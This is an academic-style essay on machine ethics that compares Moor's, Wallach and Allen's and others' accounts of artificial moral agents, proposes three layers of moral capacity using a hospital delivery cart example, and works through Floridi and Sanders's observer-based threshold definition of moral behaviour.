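# Layered moral capacities in artificial moral agents: behaviour, interpretation and decision-making

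## What an artificial moral agent is and what the three layers are

Machine ethics, a field that combines philosophy and computer science, studies how machines themselves ought to behave and how to build machines that behave that way. It usually studies artificial moral agents, which are robots or software built to take morally relevant features of a situation into account when they act. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers around a beetle because its program counts killing an animal as a harm would qualify. Wendell Wallach's *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007) lists other names for the field, such as machine morality and computational morality, and credits the phrase "artificial moral agents" to a 2000 paper by Colin Allen and colleagues.

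Much of the literature is about whether a machine is, or could ever be, a moral agent in the way an adult human is. People who have to build or approve the machine usually need to answer a narrower question. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) treat what kind of ethical decision-making machines can engage in as the pressing question. The layered approach is narrower still, dividing moral competence into three capacities that a machine may have separately: behaving in ways that count as moral, interpreting situations in moral terms, and making moral decisions.

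### The basic terms

An agent is something that acts, but people disagree about what else the word requires. The philosopher Kenneth Himma requires intentional mental states, meaning states that are about something, such as the belief that a door is open. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reproduces his definitions. Engineers usually require only that an agent sense its surroundings and respond without a person steering each move. The term "artificial moral agent" uses "agent" in the engineers' sense.

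A moral agent is an agent that can do wrong, and that others can reasonably praise or blame. Himma's definition adds the ability to choose freely, to deliberate about what one ought to do, and to apply moral rules correctly in clear cases. A moral patient is something that others can wrong. Adult humans are both, while an infant is only a patient. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) applies these terms to robots and programs, where it is easy to confuse whether a machine can do wrong with the separate question of whether anyone can wrong it. Scheessele (2018) addressed the second question in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that some existing machines have about as much moral status as plants and trees.

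A motive is the internal reason or desire from which an agent acts. Two people might hand in a lost wallet, one out of honesty and the other because a camera is pointing at them, and an onlooker would see no difference. *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters* (Headleand, 2016) draws on definitions that include motive, by Mark Rowlands, a philosopher who writes on animal morality. For Rowlands, a moral agent is responsible for its motives as well as its actions, whereas a moral subject only has to be motivated by moral considerations some of the time. Headleand, who wanted believable crowds for films and games, uses "ethic-like" for behaviour that looks morally right, whatever the motive behind it.

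Moral competence is the set of capacities that lets an agent act well across situations. A single good act is weak evidence of it, because luck or a crude rule that happens to fit can also produce one. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor held that competence is seldom all or nothing, since a robot might handle some ethical decisions well in some situations and others badly. He also distinguished competence from permission, since a woman would have good reason to choose her next meal herself even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose it.

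Authors disagree about what "artificial moral agent" should mean. van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, use the term for robots with moral reasoning capabilities. Headleand reserves it for machines that others can hold accountable for their unsupervised decisions. He calls a machine that only follows moral considerations supplied by a designer an artificial ethical agent. Tolmeijer and colleagues found the vocabulary so contested that they wrote "ethical machine" instead. The wide sense is practical because researchers can test a delivery robot without first settling whether it meets Himma's conditions. It also fits the engineering problem that Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) pose in *Why Machine Ethics?*, which is how to get artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. They put off the question of whether a machine can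 be genuinely ethical.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The best-known classification of these machines is Moor's, from 2006. It is still in use, and *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, a proposal for regulators, refines it. Moor distinguishes four kinds of machine.

- An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
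- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, in its design. A cash machine has to hand out the right amount, and it checks that the money is in the account.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even where principles conflict. Moor had no working machine to point to, so he used Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act.
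- A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

Explicit agents are the first kind to which motive applies. Moor describes them as acting *from* ethics, whereas a cash machine only acts according to it. He recommends that research aim for explicit agents, because full agents are too ambitious a target, at least for now, and implicit agents are not ambitious enough. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the same essay, Moor (2007) allowed that one machine can be of several kinds at once and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

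Critics have objected to nearly every distinction in the scheme. Headleand complains that the first two kinds fit almost any agent, and that nothing suggests an engineer would design a full ethical agent differently from an explicit one. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that Moor never defines a moral agent, so a reader cannot tell whether an aircraft's autopilot is an agent at all. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues raise the objection that matters most to anyone who has to assess a machine. Moor separates implicit from explicit agents by their internal reasoning, which is very hard for outsiders to read in a complex artificial agent. They also object that he leaves "ethical" undefined, and they tie the word to a concrete set of expectations about conduct.

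### Wallach and Allen's two scales

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales. Autonomy is how much a machine can do without a person directing it. Sensitivity is how far it can register and use morally relevant considerations. An article in Yale Scientific, written with Wallach's help, puts a hammer at zero on both scales. It puts a thermostat slightly higher because it senses temperature and can switch on a furnace, although sensing temperature is an odd example of ethical sensitivity.

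A system can be high on one scale and low on the other. An autopilot flies for hours unaided but detects almost nothing of moral relevance. A decision-support tool that alerts a physician to ethical considerations she has overlooked may detect a good deal, but it leaves her to act. Wallach reports that early work on explicit moral reasoning in computers concentrated on decision-support tools of this kind.

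Wallach uses the term operational morality for machines near the bottom of both scales, whose designers can foresee the situations the machine will meet and program a response to each. Yale Scientific gives the example of a care robot whose patient refuses to take medication, which a designer can anticipate. As autonomy and sensitivity grow, designers can no longer work out every course of action beforehand, and the machine needs what Wallach calls functional morality, a capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them itself. Full moral agency is higher on both scales than functional morality.

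### Why a ranking is not a parts list

Moor's kinds and Wallach and Allen's scales both describe the machine as a whole. Moor defines an explicit agent as one that can identify ethical information and determine what to do about it. A machine that can do only the first has no obvious place in his scheme, because it does more than an implicit agent and less than an explicit one. Calling the difference "a matter of degree" does not help the machine's maker identify what is missing.

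The sensitivity scale has a similar problem because it combines two different tasks, recognising a morally significant situation and weighing the considerations in it. Yale Scientific lists some of the questions that Wallach thinks a designer must answer: how a system recognises that it is in a morally significant situation, which information bears on the decision, and how the system determines that it has applied every consideration it should. Two machines could sit at the same point on the scale with opposite defects, where one fails to detect injuries and the other detects them but cannot respond sensibly. Telling an engineer that the product needs more moral sensitivity therefore does not specify whether to improve the camera, the injury detector or the rule for weighing harms.

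Neither scheme was meant as a list of components. Moor wanted to identify a reasonable research target. Wallach discusses capacities such as emotional intelligence, social skills and a grasp of what other people think, but concludes that whether a machine needs them depends on its job. A financial system can calculate net welfare without reading anyone's mood, while a service robot in a home has to read moods. That seems right, and it means that two machines of the same rank may need quite different parts, so a rank cannot replace a specification. Other authors do list capacities, but they use the list to decide which machines qualify as moral agents, as *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) does with moral reasoning, intentional representation and reflective endorsement.

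### The hospital cart

Hospitals already used robot couriers when Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006, so an invented example can be realistic. In this one, a delivery cart is carrying blood to a ward that is waiting for it. In a corridor, it meets a patient lying on the floor. Another cart knocked the patient down a moment earlier and is standing nearby. No staff are in sight.

The cart's ability to avoid running the patient over belongs to the **behaviour layer**, the capacity to act in ways that count as moral, whatever goes on inside the machine. A distance sensor and a rule that stops the wheels when something is close would be enough, and the same cart would stop in the same way for a dropped bag of laundry.

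The **interpretation layer** is the capacity to represent a situation, or another agent's conduct, in moral terms such as harm, norm violation and blame. In the corridor, the cart has to recognise that the thing on the floor is a person, that the person is hurt, and that the other cart caused the injury. Recognising the cause is harder, because an injury may be visible in a single camera image, but the cart has to have seen the collision or infer it from what is left. To assign blame, it would also have to consider whether the other cart's brake failed or the patient stepped out from behind a door.

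Waiting beside the patient delays the blood delivery, and driving on leaves an injured person alone. The cart could also call a nurse and then either stay or go. The **decision layer** is the capacity to compare one's own possible actions on moral grounds and choose among them. A cart that picks whichever option takes the least time also makes a choice, but that choice is route planning because it isn't made on moral grounds. Allen and colleagues raised a very similar problem when they asked whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid if that delays its owner's tasks, and whether this should be a setting the owner controls.

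The corridor example only partly supports the idea that the layers form a stack, with each level resting on the one beneath. A cart can stop safely without understanding anything. Another cart could interpret the situation without making a decision, by detecting the injury, working out which machine caused it and sending an accurate report to the nurses' station, then following a fixed instruction to continue to the ward. A program could also weigh the delivery against the patient sensibly once a nurse has typed in the facts, even if it could never have gathered those facts through its own sensors. In Moor's terms, the cart that merely stops is an implicit ethical agent, but the reporting cart and the program that relies on the nurse fall between his kinds, for different reasons.

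One practical question is what to build first. An agent can stop for the patient without any concept of injury, but it can't weigh the patient's injury against the delivery unless a sensor system or a human has already identified the injury. Some capacities therefore depend on others, and a team that starts with an elaborate decision procedure may find that it lacks the information the procedure needs.

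The layers a machine has also limit what anyone can truthfully say about it. A manufacturer might sell the cart that stops as an "ethical robot", which is true in Moor's implicit sense, but a hospital that read the phrase as a promise to look after people on the floor would be badly misled. The wording can also matter legally. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that when a machine breaks an expectation that its design was supposed to guarantee, the failure is evidence of a defect, and ordinary product liability can deal with it. They think current tort law is inadequate where the designers have left the ethical decision to the machine. If the cart drives on and the patient comes to further harm, the hospital's lawyers will want to know whether the cart could make ethical decisions itself.

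## Choosing how to divide moral competence

Researchers have divided moral competence in very different ways, mostly because they needed the divisions for different purposes. A list of moral capacities that helps an engineer specify a care robot may be no use to someone deciding whether that robot can be held responsible.

### Lists made for different jobs

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz divide moral competence with social robots in mind, which Malle defines as robots that collaborate with, look after or help people. *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots* (Schmiljun, 2019) gives Malle's 2016 list of five components: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. Malle and Scheutz have also counted the norms and the vocabulary as one component, for a total of four. Norms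 are the rules a community uses to bring its members' behaviour into line with its interests. Moral cognition, which Malle also calls moral cognition and affect, covers detecting and evaluating violations of those norms.

According to Malle, a list like this means designers no longer have to settle whether a robot counts as a "full" moral agent. They can instead choose which competences to build to suit the application. He expects some robots to have certain competences and lack others.

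Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, had a more ambitious aim. They reject externally imposed rules such as Asimov's, because a robot could follow them only if it understood them fully, reasoned perfectly and always perceived its situation accurately. They want robots that distinguish right from wrong by values of their own, which they learn through dealing with others. They think this takes seven competences:

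- Bodily grounding gives the robot values of its own, rooted in internal variables and simulated hormones.
- Development is a period of interaction in which the robot takes on the values of the people around it.
- Social emotions include shame, which they treat as an expectation of social punishment, and pride, an expectation of social reward.
- Observational learning lets the robot learn from interactions that it only watches.
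- Causal perception lets it infer from the way things move who was responsible for an outcome.
- Learning the consequences of actions lets it look for an action that will bring about a desired outcome.
- Understanding the goals of others lets it tell whether an intervention would help or hinder someone.

Balkenius and colleagues expect these competences to produce moral behaviour in combination, so designers can't pick from their list as they can from Malle's. They also admit that a robot with all seven would have no language and would struggle with symbolic norms. It might never learn, for example, why flying a flag upside down offends people.

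Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, ask when it is appropriate to hold an agent responsible for its actions. They require the agent to achieve good results for the appropriate reasons and by the appropriate means. They propose a nested series of requirements, adapted from Jordan Zlatev's account of how meaning builds up from life through consciousness to signs and language. The agent must have a suitable body and belong to a culture with moral practices. It must be alive, in the sense that it continually produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary, although it need not be biological in the conventional sense. It must have sophisticated concepts, including a concept of morality, and therefore consciousness, which Parthemore and Whitby consider inseparable from conceptual thought. Full self-consciousness is a further requirement. The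 agent must also be able to show others its moral agency through some system of signs, though not necessarily a language.

Each requirement depends on the earlier ones. A hospital cart fails at the requirement of life whether or not it recognises injuries. This makes the series a poor guide for comparing products, though it isn't a flaw in an account of responsibility.

In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) ask what a machine might need besides the ability to reason about moral information. They call these additional capacities "suprarational" and list emotions, empathy, sociability, a theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want), a grasp of what symbols mean, an embodied relationship with the environment, and consciousness. They leave the list open, and they think a machine with a narrow job may need none of these capacities. Most of them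 are best read as prerequisites, meaning capacities or resources that some other capacity needs in order to work. Wallach, Allen and Franklin also wanted to know which suprarational capacities existing models of general intelligence could already accommodate, so that nobody would have to build a moral machine from scratch.

### Where the three layers come from

None of these lists divides moral competence into layers of behaviour, interpretation and decision, and no other published proposal appears to use exactly those three. The three-way split combines several proposals. Its behaviour layer has much in common with Moor's implicit agents, which do the right thing because of how someone designed them.

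For the other two layers, the closest model is a sequence from Scheutz (2017), which Schmiljun quotes. Scheutz wants robots to detect morally charged situations, reason through them using norms, obligations and permissions, and find the action that best meets their obligations while minimising harm to humans. Detection belongs to the interpretation layer, and finding the best action to the decision layer. The reasoning in between could belong to either, depending on whether the robot is working out what has happened or what to do about it.

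The psychologist James Rest similarly divided human moral behaviour into four parts. Roughly, moral sensitivity is noticing the problem, judgement is working out what is right, motivation is giving that priority, and character is carrying it through. This division accounts for people who know what is right but don't do it. A cart could fail in the same way if its planner chose to stop but its wheel controller didn't execute the command.

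Headleand also built a three-layer architecture, Trilogy, but divided it into sensing, thinking and acting. Emotion, cognition and motivation are all in the thinking layer. These layers describe how information passes through a simulated character, and a character with no moral capacities could have the same three.

### Mapping the lists onto the layers

| Proposal | Behaviour | Interpretation | Decision | Spans layers or fits none |
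|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz | Action | Moral cognition | Moral decision making | Norms and vocabulary; affect; communication |
| Balkenius and colleagues | None | Causal perception; understanding others' goals | Learning the consequences of actions | Bodily grounding; development; social emotions; observational learning |
| Parthemore and Whitby | Suitable body | Moral concepts, used to describe situations | Moral concepts, used as reasons for acting | Cultural setting; life; consciousness; sign use |
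| Wallach and colleagues | Embodied relationship with the environment | Theory of mind; grasp of symbols | None, because the list is additional to moral reasoning | Emotions; empathy; sociability; consciousness |
| Scheutz's sequence | Executing the action | Detecting a morally charged situation | Finding the best action | Reasoning with norms |
| Rest | Character | Sensitivity | Judgement; motivation | None |

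The behaviour column has few entries because the papers are mainly about what happens before an act. The last column has many because the lists mix different kinds of item. Deciding is something a robot does, development is how it became able to decide, and being alive is a condition it either meets or doesn't.

The word "judgement" can also mislead anyone comparing the lists. Malle uses it for evaluating a norm violation, which is interpretation. Wallach and colleagues use it for the quick, intuitive selection of a response, as opposed to deliberation, so their sense belongs in the decision column. They add that such judgements may be mere prejudices.

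Communication doesn't fit neatly into one layer because it draws on all three. A robot that reproaches someone has to recognise the offence and decide to respond, and the reproach is itself behaviour. The reproach need not be spoken, as Balkenius and colleagues expect their robot to reproach an aggressor by expressing its feelings without language. For most products it seems sensible to specify communication separately, because a robot could interpret and decide well and still explain itself badly to a frightened patient.

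Affect, meaning emotion and feeling, is harder to place because researchers disagree about whether a robot should have it. Balkenius and colleagues treat social emotions as central to moral behaviour, both as reactions that the robot reads in other people and as values that guide its own choices. Malle pairs affect with cognition, but also lists affective states among the influences on human decisions. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), he says robots will have the advantage of being free of intense emotions such as anger, envy and fear, which can bias moral judgement. Both positions could be right if detecting distress in others and being distressed are separate abilities, as they surely can be in a machine. Anyone writing a specification should therefore state which of the two they mean by "affect".

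The table's main columns omit consciousness for a different reason. Parthemore and Whitby make it a condition of being a moral agent, which concerns the machine's status. Wallach and colleagues focus more on what consciousness does, which they say is to bring the most pressing information to the attention of the whole system. This would help with both interpretation and decision-making. They concede that machines without it can make moral decisions in many situations by applying rules to the information at hand. A builder can therefore specify all three layers without first settling whether the machine will be conscious.

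### Whether the layers have an order

The hospital cart example gave reason to doubt that the layers form a stack. Only the decision layer depends on another layer, and even that claim needs a qualification.

A machine can behave protectively without interpreting its situation. In the Robohub article, Malle describes protective features as the simplest form of machine morality and gives the example of an iron that switches itself off after a certain time. The timer doesn't detect whether a child is nearby or whether the iron is face down on a shirt. An engineer interpreted the risk in advance and set the number of minutes. This works as long as the engineer foresaw the danger.

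The same principle can produce more elaborate conduct. In *Towards ethical robots*, Headleand, ap Cenydd and Teahan (2016) configured simple agents called Vessels to simulate egoism and altruism. They took the idea from Braitenberg vehicles, imaginary machines whose sensors drive their motors directly. Depending on its wiring, a vehicle turns towards a light or away from it, and an onlooker may see this as aggression or fear. Such a machine can behave altruistically without representing another agent's need.

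A robot can likewise be able to interpret behaviour morally without being able to make moral decisions. Malle suggests that a robot could learn norms by watching films and television, with people helping it to categorise what it sees. It would build a catalogue of normal behaviour, violations, and the responses to them. Such a system could monitor a corridor and flag misconduct correctly without ever choosing an action on moral grounds. Malle says that for the robot to follow the norms as well, someone has to connect them to its action system, where they constrain its planning. Building that connection is a separate engineering task, and a robot that has it may still act in ways that conflict with its judgements.

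Raising an alarm is arguably an action, but a monitor can do it without a decision layer, by following a fixed rule such as sending a report whenever a score passes a threshold. If the monitor considers whether a report might get an innocent nurse dismissed, and holds back for that reason, it has a decision layer.

A decision layer fails without interpretation. Suppose the hospital cart can wait beside the fallen patient, drive on, or call a nurse and then drive on. Its rule is to choose the option with the least expected harm and break ties by the shortest delay. If the cart has not registered the injury, it calculates zero expected harm for every option. The three options tie, so the cart takes the quickest one and drives on. The rule worked as its designers intended, and a better rule for weighing harms would have made no difference.

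According to Wallach and colleagues, a machine has to do more than apply a rule. It also has to recognise a morally significant situation and the facts that bear on it, estimate whether it should look for more information, and judge what other agents intend, all in the time available for acting. Most of this is interpretation, though the interpretation can come from outside the machine, as when a nurse types in the facts.

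Some learning systems look like counterexamples because they seem to choose well without representing harm. In Q-learning, a standard technique that Balkenius and colleagues discuss, a robot stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and usually picks the action with the highest value. If people reacted with pain whenever it hit them, the value of hitting will be low, and the robot will avoid it. But something had to recognise the pain during training, and the robot has only a number left when it chooses. According to Balkenius and colleagues, the method's main limitation is that the robot doesn't remember what its action led to. It seems better to class such a robot as having well-trained behaviour. Balkenius and colleagues also describe a robot that stores pairs of actions and outcomes, so that it can compare the outcomes themselves. If it also represents some of those outcomes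 as harms, it has a decision layer in the full sense.

An agent can keep interpreting a situation while it decides what to do. Wallach and colleagues work with LIDA, a computer model of human cognition. In LIDA, a proposed action can call up a rule against it, along with related memories, and the model may then alter the proposal and evaluate it again. A cart built this way might not detect that the patient's arm lies across its path until it is planning to drive on.

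### Schmiljun's objection

Schmiljun thinks component lists are the wrong way to describe moral competence because they suggest that moral cognition, communication and the rest are separate objects that a designer can swap or leave out. He also thinks they focus on the cognitive side of morality and neglect moral orientation, the principles that an agent prefers to act on.

The distinction between moral orientation and moral competence comes from the psychologist Georg Lind. He defines moral competence as the ability to resolve conflicts by one's own moral principles, through thought and discussion rather than force or deceit. Orientation refers to the principles themselves. Following the developmental psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, Lind recognises six types, ranging from avoiding injury to oneself, through respect for the laws and order of society, to universal principles of justice. He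 treats orientation and competence as two aspects of the same behaviour rather than components of it.

The distinction matters because two hospital carts could have the same capacities and still act differently. One might always follow the ward's rules, and the other might always give priority to whoever is worst off. Both could apply their principle consistently and with sensitivity to the circumstances, so they would score the same on a checklist of capacities. But if the ward's rules put blood deliveries first, the carts would treat the patient on the floor differently.

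Malle and Scheutz have a good reply to Schmiljun's objection, and most of it comes from Schmiljun himself. He remarks that orientation is close to Malle's "system of norms", and that Malle, like Lind and Kohlberg, speaks of a hierarchy of norms. A robot's orientation would then be the norms in that system and their order of precedence. Schmiljun concludes that the two accounts can be merged. He is also less strict about separability than his objection suggests. He asks whether robots need all six types of orientation, and he considers moral competence unnecessary in a robot vacuum cleaner. Malle wanted designers to make these choices about what to include.

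The reply only partly answers the objection, because a buyer who knows that a robot has a system of norms still doesn't know which norms are in it. Malle answers in the Robohub article that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does, but this helps only if those norms are good. Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's morality will depend on where it spends its formative years. They nevertheless say that it will be moral because it acts consistently with its own appraisals, a standard that a robot raised among bullies would also meet.

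The same objection applies to the three-way split, since a machine can have all three layers and still rank its norms very badly. Any report of which layers a machine has should also list its norms and their order of priority.

### Coarse and fine divisions

A coarse division is better for assessment because an assessor can check whether almost any machine acts acceptably, represents situations in moral terms, and compares its options on moral grounds. The layers are capacities, so a single neural network could have all three without separate modules for them. Finer lists tend to presuppose a particular design. If a list includes simulated hormones, for example, an assessor will find none in a scheduling program and learn nothing about how the program treats people.

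Builders need more detail. If a team's cart sees the injured patient but blames the wrong machine, the team needs to know that the fault is in causal perception, and "improve interpretation" is too vague to tell them that. A fine division also helps with planning, because the parts come from different research fields. Wallach and colleagues point out that work on emotion, social interaction and consciousness in machines proceeds at its own pace in each field, and that researchers in those fields are not specifically trying to build moral machines. Builders may be able to adopt components developed for other purposes.

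The drawback of a fine division is that it can make shared abilities look separate. Wallach and colleagues argue that moral thinking relies on the same general processes as other thinking. Theory of mind, for instance, helps a robot assign blame and predict how a patient will react to being left alone. A team that built theory of mind separately for each layer would waste effort and might produce a robot with two conflicting models of the same patient.

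An assessor can reasonably start with the three layers and use a finer list only where a machine fails. If the cart stops safely but never reports an injury, the assessor can test separately whether it detects people, recognises distress and works out causes. Which of these tests matter depends on the job. Malle observes that a robot that has learned how to behave in a home for the elderly may be poorly prepared for a kindergarten. A robot therefore needs new tests when it moves to a new setting, even if its software has not changed.

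## Defining moral behaviour by what an observer can see

When the hospital cart stops for a patient on the floor, a corridor camera can record how quickly it stopped and how far from the patient, but not why. An engineer might say that a rule cut power to the wheels, a nurse might say that the cart was being careful, and a philosopher might deny that it had any reason of its own. All three could agree on the measurements and still disagree about the explanation. For a team that has to show that its cart behaves acceptably, the measurements are more useful than these explanations.

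An observer-based definition of moral behaviour refers only to what a specified observer can record and the standard the observer applies to that record. It suits the behaviour layer and leaves open whether the machine can also interpret a situation or make a moral decision.

What a machine's makers intended is a poor substitute for a record of its behaviour. Davenport (2014), in *Moral Mechanisms*, points out that manufacturers normally try to consider every condition under which a product might go wrong, but can't do this for a machine that rewires itself as it learns. Allen and colleagues describe a similar problem in machines that don't learn. Hundreds of engineers in different companies may each build a part, and perhaps none can predict how the whole machine will respond to a new situation.

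### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004) present the best-known theory of this kind in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They call their subject "mind-less morality" and first require people to state what they are observing.

An observable, in their sense, is a variable with a declared type of value, together with a statement of the feature it represents. For example, "the cart's speed over the floor, in metres per second" is an observable. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A level that contains all the observables of another, plus at least one more, is the lower, or more concrete, of the two.

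Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with three people discussing an object they never name. A collector mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, a tinkerer mentions the replacement engine and worn leather, and an economist mentions the fuel consumption and resale value. They are probably talking about a car. Their descriptions are all correct and don't contradict one another, because each uses different observables. People who disagree about whether a robot "behaves ethically" may also be using different observables without realising it.

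The paper also uses Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence as an example. Turing first specified what a judge could observe, which was a typed conversation and the time each reply took. He then set a condition for passing, without trying to define intelligence in general.

Floridi and Sanders deny that this is relativism, the view that any description is as good as any other. People can rank levels by how well they serve a purpose, for example by how informative they are or how well they fit the data. A hospital that wants to know whether patients are safe can reject a level that includes only the cart's battery charge and paint colour.

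### Three conditions for being an agent

Once the level is fixed, Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if it has three properties at that level:

- Interactivity means that the system and its environment can act on each other. The cart brakes when a visitor steps out of a doorway, and the visitor moves aside for the cart.
- Autonomy means that the system can change its state without responding directly to anything outside it. A parked cart that sets off on its round with no outside signal does this.
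- Adaptability means that the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. A cart that begins to slow down at a certain doorway after several near misses there has changed one of its rules.

The third property depends heavily on the level. Floridi and Sanders show this with Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie, who described it in 1961, built it from matchboxes and beads. There is one box for each of some 300 positions, and the coloured beads in a box stand for the possible moves. To choose a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made. If it wins or ties, the operator adds more beads of the same colours. After enough games Menace stops losing.

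Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees it respond to its opponent and make its own moves, but can't see it learn. At that level it isn't adaptive, so it isn't an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve and can correctly call it an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing a bead at random, and that only the number of beads changes. At this lowest level, Menace again isn't an agent.

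Similarly, a nurse who notices that the hospital cart has started slowing down at the doorway would see an adaptive machine, while the programmer would see a stored count of near misses and a fixed instruction to slow down wherever the count exceeds three. Floridi and Sanders think the nurse's level is often the appropriate one for modern software, because most users have no access to the code.

### From agent to moral agent

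Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such actions.

They ask the reader to imagine watching two agents, H and W, in a hospital. Both take in information about a patient, act on it without anyone directing them, and revise their methods as treatments succeed or fail. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is an artificial agent, but the observables don't show which is which. They argue that if the reader can't tell the two apart, the class of moral agents has to include the artificial one.

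The argument shows only that the two are alike at the chosen level, and someone who thinks a moral agent must have intentions will object that this level leaves them out. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has reliable access to intentions, even in people. A builder can use the part of the theory that evaluates conduct without settling that dispute.

### The threshold

A threshold function takes the values of all the observables at a given moment and returns a single value. People agree beforehand on a tolerance, the highest value they will accept. An agent is morally good at that level if the function's value never exceeds the tolerance, and morally evil, in the wording of Floridi and Sanders, "if some action violates" the threshold.

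One of their examples is an imaginary hospital thermostat that monitors the patients' well-being as well as the temperature. The function is the distance between how well the patients are and how well they should be, and the thermostat is good if it keeps that distance within the tolerance. Another is a program that filters unwanted email. In earlier work they called such a filter bad if it misjudged any message, but because the filter keeps learning, they now consider it more realistic to allow a fixed percentage of errors.

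Floridi and Sanders say that human beings choose the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement, so the moral content comes from people and not from the mathematics. In one example, they imagine a version of Menace inside a commercial computer game and call its behaviour unethical if it still loses after a reasonable learning period, since a game that is too easy might not sell. They admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that the method can be applied with a commercial standard as easily as with a moral one. Because the verdict depends on which standard is chosen, anyone who reads the verdict also needs to see the standard.

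### A worked example

The following case is invented. A hospital requires its delivery cart to travel at no more than 0.5 metres per second whenever it is within 1 metre of a person. A corridor camera provides two observables, the distance *d* to the nearest person in metres and the cart's speed *v* in metres per second. The threshold function is

f(d, v) = v if d ≤ 1, and f(d, v) = 0 if d > 1,

and the tolerance is 0.5. The camera logs a reading every ten seconds.

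| Moment | Distance *d* (m) | Speed *v* (m/s) | f(d, v) | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |

At moment 3 the cart passed someone at 0.7 metres per second, which is 0.2 above the tolerance. Under the strict rule, this single violation makes the cart's conduct over the period morally bad at this level of abstraction. "Evil" is an odd word for such a small excess, and the cart would be classified the same way under the strict rule if it had run someone down. A softer reading, on which an agent is evil to the extent that its actions violate the threshold, would allow for degrees.

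A hospital could instead tolerate a certain rate of violations, as with the email filter. It would then have to decide which readings to count. The cart broke the limit in one of five readings, a rate of 20 per cent, but only two of the five were taken near a person, and the rate for those two is 50 per cent. The second figure seems better, because a manufacturer could lower the first just by sending the cart down empty corridors.

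Now suppose the engineers adjust the brakes and the cart repeats the run. The readings are the same except that the speed at moment 3 is 0.4 instead of 0.7. The function never exceeds 0.4, so the log is clean and the verdict is good.

The hospital then learns that a patient in the corridor called for help just before moment 5, and it adds a third observable. Let *h* be 1 if someone within 5 metres has called for help in the past ten seconds and the cart has neither stopped nor alerted staff, and 0 otherwise. The new function returns 1 whenever *h* is 1 and otherwise returns the same value as the old one. At moment 5 the cart was still travelling at 1.0 metre per second and had alerted nobody, so the function returns 1 and the cart fails. The cart's movements are the same as before, but the new definition also counts its failure to stop or alert staff.

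People object to machines for what they fail to do. *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics* gives the example of the Uber car that did not brake for a pedestrian in Arizona. Omissions are easy to miss when a team chooses its observables, because a log of speeds and distances has no entry for a failure to help.

The new verdict is the same whether or not the cart has a microphone. Without one, the cart could not have responded, but it still fails because the definition covers what happened, not what the machine could detect. An engineer may find this unfair, but the hospital needs to know that patients can't rely on the cart.

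The cart in this example may not be an agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria, since a fixed speed rule isn't adaptive. The calculation still works, so a builder can use the threshold without accepting their account of agency.

### Accountability without responsibility

Judging the cart's conduct to be bad is different from blaming the cart. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for anything morally good or bad that it brings about. To be responsible as well, it must have had the right intentional states, and praise or blame makes sense only if it did.

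Their clearest human example is Oedipus, who tried hard not to kill his father but killed him unknowingly. He was the source of the evil without being responsible for it. They also mention search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives while playing what to them is a game, and small children, whose parents correct them long before holding them responsible. In all these cases people evaluate conduct, and sometimes try to change it, without assigning blame.

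Changing a machine's conduct means engineering. Floridi and Sanders compare it to building higher banks along a river that floods, which nobody would regard as punishing the river. They suggest a scale of measures for artificial agents, from monitoring and modification, through disconnection from the network, to deletion without a backup. They note that anti-virus programs already treat infected files in roughly this way.

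According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, moral responsibility sometimes overlaps with accountability, and *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* holds that only conscious beings can sensibly be accountable. An incident report that calls a cart "accountable" should therefore say that the word means "the source of the harm", or a lawyer may read much more into it.

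Floridi and Sanders call the machine accountable, even though people built it, because it is often impossible to find the person responsible. Teams write software from specifications that others drew up, they include components of uncertain origin, and maintenance staff alter the result for years afterwards. If investigators must find a guilty human before they can name the machine as the source of the harm, they may never name a source. This is a fair point about investigations, although a manufacturer could easily misuse it.

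### Altruism without motives

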